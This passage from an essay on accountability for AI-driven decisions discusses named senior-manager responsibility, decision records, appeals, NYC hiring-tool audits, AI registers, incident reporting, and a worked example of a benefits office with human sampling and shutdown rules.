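Britain has required something like named ownership in banking since 2016, and later extended it to most of the financial industry. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers escaped blame by saying they hadn't known about a problem or that a committee had made the decision. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank must tell regulators in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but they must prove that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first passed a tougher version that required the manager to prove she had taken reasonable steps, but withdrew it before regulators used it.

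The most relevant case involved ordinary banking software. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform that worked so badly that up to 1.9 million people couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had accepted a supplier's assurances that the platform was ready without checking them properly. A manager who accepts a vendor's accuracy figure for an AI model without checking it could fail in the same way.

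Critics say such regimes create scapegoats, and Abarca's case partly supports them. TSB's board had approved the move, but he is the only person regulators have publicly fined over it. However, his responsibility for the supplier was on record before the failure, and regulators had to show what he should have done differently. That is fairer than the position of the technology executives, who say they expect to be blamed for systems they never approved. A manager under such a regime can also protect herself by asking in writing for more reviewers. If her superior refuses, the request shows who made that choice.

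It's hard to say how well the regime works. Fines have been rare, which could mean that managers behave better or that regulators seldom pursue misconduct. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank regulator, a large majority of firms said the regime had improved behaviour, but they were assessing themselves and reporting to their own supervisor. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed simplifying the regime to reduce its cost to firms.

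### Records that let someone reconstruct a case

A named owner still can't explain why Joan's claim was refused if nobody has kept a record of the decision. The office needs to save her claim exactly as the model received it, the model's version, settings and output, and what any reviewer saw before approving that output. It should also record how long the reviewer had the file open, because otherwise it would have a record of Daniel clicking "approve" but no record that he had only five seconds to review the case.

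Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same claim can produce a different answer the next time. The office must keep the original output and run the claim again many times. If the model refuses Joan's claim in 30 runs out of 100, her original refusal was partly bad luck. A single rerun would have a 30 percent chance of producing another refusal, which would hide the part chance played. These tests require the version of the model that decided her claim, so the contract should make the vendor keep that version for as long as claimants can appeal.

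No experiment has measured how much records improve accountability, but the documented cases suggest that records often determine who wins a dispute. Moffatt had a screenshot, while the sub-postmasters lacked the fault records they needed. In the Workato survey, nearly a third of executives chose the ability to audit and reverse an AI agent's actions as something they most wanted to regain. Being able to audit an action doesn't always mean being able to reverse it. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't unsend 18,000 emails. Keeping records also puts privacy at risk, so a store of everyone's payslips needs protection and a date for deletion.

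### Appeals that change more than one case

An appeals process helps only if claimants use it and the person who hears the appeal can reverse the decision. Few patients appeal against insurers' denials, though most who appeal win. When an appeal succeeds, the office should therefore look for other people refused on the same grounds, so that it can correct their cases too. If a model wrongly refuses 100 people for the same reason and 18 appeal, correcting only those 18 cases leaves 82 people without their money.

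Agencies have a reason not to look for errors, because each correction costs money. Robodebt continued partly because tribunal rulings against it were not published. Australia replaced that tribunal in October 2024, and the new one must publish decisions that reach a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy. A ruling like Carney's should therefore be harder to ignore.

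Speed matters as much as authority. Joan wouldn't have fallen behind if the office had kept paying her rent until someone heard her appeal. But people with hopeless cases would then have a reason to appeal too, and the office would have to recover money from tenants who had spent it. A short deadline for the office limits both problems.

### New York City's hiring audits

Audits don't depend on anyone complaining. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. It covers statistical formulas as well as neural networks. The main measure is the *impact ratio*:

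impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 20 percent of men and 15 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. An employer can publish this ratio and keep using the tool, because the law imposes no duty to act on a disparity, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, since a tool that rejected people at random would score close to 1.

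What auditors examine can change the result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave open whether they examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Suppose the tool advances 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women, and recruiters then hire a tenth of those men and a fifth of those women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.5 for the tool but 1 for the whole process, because the employer hires 4 percent of each group. An audit of only the whole process would miss the tool's disparity, which kept some women from reaching recruiters who might have favoured them.

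Few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of nineteen in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer with a bad ratio has little reason to decide that it does. Publishing the figure could invite a discrimination suit, while penalties for violations start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

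The city rarely checked whether employers complied with its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called its enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Officials had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, and applicants often didn't know a tool was screening them, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduces. People can't complain about a tool they don't know about, so a regulator that waits for complaints will find few breaches.

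According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city agreed to most of the recommendations. So far, the law has tested a weak kind of audit, in which the employer decides whether it needs one and may ignore the result. Independent tests can do much more, as the University of Michigan's study of Epic's first sepsis model showed.

### How complete are public registers?

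A public register lists the systems that agencies use, so that a journalist or lawyer can find one before it is in the news. The British template also includes a field for the senior official responsible. But registers can be incomplete. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that central government bodies were using or trying out, and found only about 5 percent of them in the national register, which had opened almost two years earlier. Britain made its register compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but it contained only 33 records by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Both registers have grown since, but showing that they are more complete would take an independent count of the systems agencies use.

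New York has had the same problem. In 2025 the comptroller found that the state had no inventory of its AI, according to a statement reposted by Public Personnel Law (2025). New York City publishes an annual list, and the latest contained a record number of tools, but the city relies on agencies to report their own, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Auditors could check the list against purchase records, since agencies have usually paid for the models they forget to register.

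Australia's royal commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to review, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The government began consulting on a general law in November 2024. Parliament has already passed a narrower duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions these are. Someone with a false debt could learn from the policy that a program was involved, but the duty gives her no right to an explanation or a review.

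### Reporting incidents

Incident reports add to registers of AI systems by showing which systems have failed. Many companies would keep failures quiet unless they were required to report them. More than a third of the executives in the Workato survey said their organisation would try to resolve a serious AI incident discreetly, and nearly a quarter thought it would publicly blame the vendor.

A legal duty to report helps if someone can check the reports. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car, which used neural networks to recognise what was around it, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging, but the car's cameras had recorded it. The company later agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million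 for the omission and a further $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report, and neither penalty depended on how well the car had driven.

Punishing people for what they report would discourage reporting. American aviation has dealt with this since the 1970s by letting pilots and others report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations if they report them promptly. A benefit office could treat its clerks the same way and discipline only those who conceal a fault.

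### Keeping people who can take the work back

An owner who finds a fault can't stop the system if nobody else can do its work. Keeping every caseworker would prevent this but would remove most of the saving.

British financial regulation offers a compromise. Banks must set a limit on how long an important service can be down before the disruption causes intolerable harm, and test whether they could stay within it. A benefit office could run a similar test by switching off its model for a day without warning. It would lose a day's productivity, but the test would show better than a written plan whether staff can still decide claims.

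### A claims office that can answer

Suppose Joan's city rebuilds its office this way. The office receives 2,000 claims a week. A caseworker spends half an hour on a claim and an hour on an appeal, has 30 hours a week for this work, and costs $70,000 a year. With 120 appeals a week, doing everything by hand would take 38 caseworkers and cost $2.66 million a year.

The city buys a neural network model instead and puts the office head's name on every letter. The model refers 200 unusual claims a week to caseworkers. The caseworkers decide another 200, picked at random, without seeing the model's answer. This keeps them in practice and lets the city measure how often the model is wrong. The model decides the other 1,600.

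| Item | Staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model | | $300,000 |
| Random sample, unusual claims and appeals | 11 caseworkers | $770,000 |
| Reserve staff from other departments, who practise one day a month | 7 people | $25,000 |
| Keeping records and rerunning disputed claims | 1 engineer | $110,000 |
| Independent audit | | $80,000 |
| Storage, register entry and incident reports | | $30,000 |
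| Total | | $1,315,000 |

The office saves about $1.35 million a year compared with doing everything by hand. A version with only the model and four caseworkers for appeals would cost $580,000 a year, which is $735,000 less than the current office. The city therefore pays about $7 a claim to be able to answer for the office's decisions, and it still keeps about two-thirds of the possible saving.

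The city also decides in advance when to switch the model off. Tests suggest that it gets 2 percent of claims wrong, so the random sample should contain about four errors a week. If a week's sample contains ten or more, the software stops issuing decisions, and the head must give written reasons to override the shutdown. At an error rate of 2 percent, chance alone would trigger a shutdown less than once in two years. If the rate rose to 6 percent, there would be about a 77 percent chance of a shutdown in the first week and about a 95 percent chance of one within two weeks.

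That limit wouldn't catch Joan's problem. If five claims a week include a five-week payslip, the sample will often contain none of them, and even all five would fall short of the limit of ten. The office therefore has a second rule. When three appeals in a month succeed for the same reason, the model stops deciding claims of that kind, and caseworkers look for earlier claims of that kind.

If the whole model stops, a written rule provisionally renews the 1,200 or so claims in which nothing has changed. The other 800 take 400 hours and the appeals take 120, for a total of 520. The 11 caseworkers and 7 reserves have 540 hours between them, so they can just keep up, although other departments have to do without the seven reserves until the model restarts. The head can stop the model by herself but needs the city auditor's agreement to restart it, because she will be under the most pressure to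 save money when making that decision.

These figures are invented, and the result depends most on how many claims the model can handle. If it had to refer 1,000 claims a week instead of 200, the office would need 24 caseworkers and would save only about $435,000. The city might then reasonably decide to keep all 38 and not buy the model.
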